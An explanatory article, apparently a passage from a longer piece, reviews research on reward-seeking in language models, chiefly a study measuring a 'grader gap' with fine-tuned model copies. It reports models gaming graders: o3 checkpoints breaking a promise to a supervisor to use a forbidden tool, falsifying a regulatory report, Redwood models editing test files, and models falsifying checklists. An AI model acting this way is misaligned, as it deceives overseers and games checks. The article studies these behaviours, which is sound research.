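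Unlike an RL² agent, most language models don't receive reward as an input. The grader's score goes to the training algorithm, and the model usually sees no reward number at test, so an experimenter has no reward input to alter. An RL² agent's assumptions also all come from its training tasks, whereas a language model is first trained on human text, including text about graders, users and AI companies, which may explain some of its behaviour on a new task.

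### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* in July 2026. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

One of their tests uses a choice of programming style. In Python, a programmer can build a list in one line with a list comprehension or add the items one at a time with a for-loop. The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each (trained it a little further) on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe how AI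 models respond, because the copies might then imitate those descriptions. Both copies then answered ordinary programming requests that mentioned neither preference.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of programs that have feature $f$, here comprehensions. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other party prefers its opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. A model that wrote comprehensions 90% of the time whatever it believed would have a gap of zero, so the subtraction removes the effect of the model's ordinary habits. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the measured gap between grader and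 users was 29 points.

A rate close to 0 or 100% can't move much further in that direction, so many of the results use the log-odds of $R$, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, instead of $R$ itself. On this scale, a change from 50% to 80% is an increase of 1.4, and a change from 95% to 99% is an increase of 1.7.

### Why another party has to disagree

Early versions of the experiment, which changed only one party's preference, didn't work because the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. In one version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model that acts only on its users' preferences could likewise infer them from the grader's.

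The two-armed bandit task with swapped rewards had the same flaw until a lamp was added to it. For a language model, documents about what users want can serve the same purpose as the lamp.

This only works if the model considers the users' preference when it writes the program. The OpenAI models in the main experiment could usually answer direct questions about who preferred what, but when their reasoning on a coding task mentioned a preference, it was almost always the grader's. A model that doesn't consider that users prefer for-loops could still write comprehensions in an attempt to please those users. Beliefs can affect behaviour without appearing in the written reasoning, so the models' beliefs about the users may still carry over to coding tasks, but the results don't show whether the models weigh both parties' preferences or mostly consider one.

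### A gap that grew during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints may behave differently from the released model.

Højmark and colleagues tested three choices of style: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that handles errors or code that stops at them. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law against one another in every possible pair, expecting the EU law to matter least. This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

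On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew against all three other parties between the earliest and latest checkpoints, and the estimated probability that each increase was real was almost 100%. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less. Between users and leadership, for example, the estimated probability of any increase was only 62%. Training therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

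The increase was clearest on short Python tasks. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank, with a 17% probability that it had grown.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the invented preferences more often. On ten of the 14 task sets, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the trend. When they kept only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still almost certainly grew, but this filter left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets. All the evidence comes from a single training run.

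### Breaking a promise

Using the wrong quotation marks harms no one, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model has to complete a program, but to get access to the editing tool it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing by any means and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents describe the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

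| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint went against the leadership's wishes in both conditions. In one run, its reasoning included the fact that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then concluded that the grader would run tests that would fail without the tool, so it promised not to use the tool and used it anyway.

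Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing. Only the documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. One would expect this if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished programs, as graders of code usually do.

Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they all discuss honesty. Testing a single fine-tuned copy would therefore have been misleading, and comparing the copies is more reliable. In a second test, the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report. The gap between the copies was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

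### Testing the measure on models with known habits

To test whether the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. The training worked less well for the user-pleasing version, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think their training was too weak to overcome this.

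These models had learned by imitating examples, so they are a limited guide to what reinforcement learning produces. Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, are a better test because Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning. They were rewarded for passing the tests on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table gives the gap on comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents. Kimi K2.5 is a Chinese model.

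| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so learning only to edit tests would not explain a change in a model's programming style. The larger gaps suggest a broader habit of producing whatever graders reward. Redwood's researchers had also judged, from watching the training, that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

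### An end in itself or a means

A model might follow its grader because the grader's approval is its final goal (terminal reward-seeking) or because approval serves another goal, such as avoiding changes to its weights (instrumental reward-seeking). While a grader is watching, both kinds of model choose whatever they believe the grader rewards, so they have the same grader gap.

Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers should behave differently once the grader loses its influence. Højmark and colleagues point out that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy a grader that can't affect anything it cares about. An experimenter could add documents describing graders whose scores no longer change a model's weights or decide whether a company uses it. If the gap between models given different beliefs about what is rewarded then disappeared, that would suggest an instrumental motive.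 If it persisted, the motive could be terminal, or the model might just be following a habit.

The study's distinction also differs from the one between true and observed reward. The outer loop maximises the grader's score during training, so a model that follows its grader may be faithfully pursuing the outer objective. The conflict is between that objective and what the developers wanted, which the outer loop measures only through the grader.

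### Stating the preference in the prompt

It would be much easier to state in the prompt what the grader rewards, and this sometimes has a striking effect. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of data, which described a grader that rewards even numbers.

When the researchers repeated the style experiment this way, both the early and late checkpoints sided with the grader, but the gap didn't grow from the early checkpoint to the late one and often shrank. Højmark and colleagues think models recognise a stated conflict as a test and start reasoning about what the tester wants. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its gap whatever its aims.

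The researchers trust the fine-tuning result more, partly because it agrees with their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. But the experiment was supposed to test that expectation, so the agreement shouldn't count for much. The result with Redwood's models is a better reason to trust fine-tuning, although the prompt method also passed a check by correctly identifying which party a model had been instructed to please.

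### Rewards in the context

Some researchers do show language models their rewards by adding each past answer and its reward to the context. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories and more general requests into 150. The model had no list of the categories. After each guess, it was told in words whether the guess was right. In the version below, the context for each new query contained a random tenth of the past guesses the researchers had kept.

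| Past guesses in the context | Final accuracy, 77 categories | Final accuracy, 150 categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All, accurate feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All, a tenth of the feedback inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All, feedback inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Only right guesses | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Only wrong guesses | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy on the two tasks started at 17.2% and 24.6%. It rose by about 14 points on each without feedback, although Monea and colleagues describe the gains without feedback as negligible. Accurate feedback added another 15 to 19 points. The largest gains came from deleting the wrong guesses. In that condition, the researchers' program had already used the reward to pick out good examples, and the model only had to imitate them.

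In the inverted condition, which is the closest to Hubinger's test, every wrong guess brought praise. A model that chose answers only to maximise praise could have picked an irrelevant category each time, and its accuracy would have fallen towards zero. Instead, accuracy rose to about the level it reached without feedback, probably because the category names indicate the right answer whatever the feedback. For example, a query about a declined transfer obviously belongs under "declined transfer".

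This is still weak evidence about the model's aims. The model was prompted to answer correctly, and it may have been unable to make sense of feedback that contradicted the names. Monea and colleagues also replaced the names with meaningless labels, and without feedback the model learned nothing. With only correct guesses in its context, Llama's accuracy on the 150 categories rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. If the feedback on meaningless labels were inverted, the labels would give the model no other indication of the correct answer, so following the feedback would be reasonable whatever the model's aims.

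Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave GPT-4.1 numerical rewards in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted each puzzle 50 times. A second copy of GPT-4.1 scored every step, and the first was given its earlier attempts with these scores. It solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made 50 independent attempts. Setting every reward to 0 reduced performance. As in the maze experiments, though, 0 is an ordinary reward with its own meaning, which here is that 24 can't be reached from that step.

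Song and colleagues used random rewards to test whether a model's attention responds to the reward number itself. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, five past attempts at a writing task and randomly labelled each with a reward of 1 or 10. They then examined 2,048 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier text it draws on. In 597 of them, attention to an attempt was correlated with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Since the labels were unrelated to the quality of the writing, these heads must have been responding to the number. The test measured only attention, so it doesn't show how the labels changed what the model wrote.

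In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the answer contained. After 200 rounds the reward reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The model evidently learned from the scores, but it may partly have learned to write more, since a longer text covers more of the wording.

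All of these experiments test whether a model can use reward, but they provide little evidence about whether it is motivated to. Song and colleagues' instructions asked for answers that "can achieve higher rewards", so a model that was only following instructions would have done the same. A model's use of reward can still have unwelcome results. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed models their low rewards and asked them to reflect and try again. Some began to falsify a checklist of their work, which they rarely or never did on a first attempt.

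### A belief in the weights and a signal in the input

Fine-tuning on documents roughly corresponds to changing the starting belief $b_0$ in the earlier belief formula, while altering a reward input changes the evidence that arrives afterwards. An altered reward may be an unfamiliar number, like the false 3 in Darkroom2, which the agent could misread. The fine-tuned language model receives only an ordinary programming request, but it may fail to recall what the documents said or may not believe it.

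Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, whereas altering an input does not. Strictly, the grader gap describes the two fine-tuned copies, and Højmark and colleagues have to assume that the documents changed nothing important except the intended beliefs. Random variation is probably a smaller problem. They fine-tuned a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents, and its final rate of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%.

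The most important difference from an RL² agent is that a model trained on the documents doesn't have to learn from the results of its actions. It already has information about what each choice would earn, like the comparison group in Hubinger's proposal that is shown its rewards in advance. A language model could therefore have a large grader gap even if the scores in its context don't affect its choices. To compare the effects of the documents and the scores directly, an experimenter could fine-tune a model on documents about a grader that rewards comprehensions, then fill its context with past programs in which for-loops earned the higher scores.
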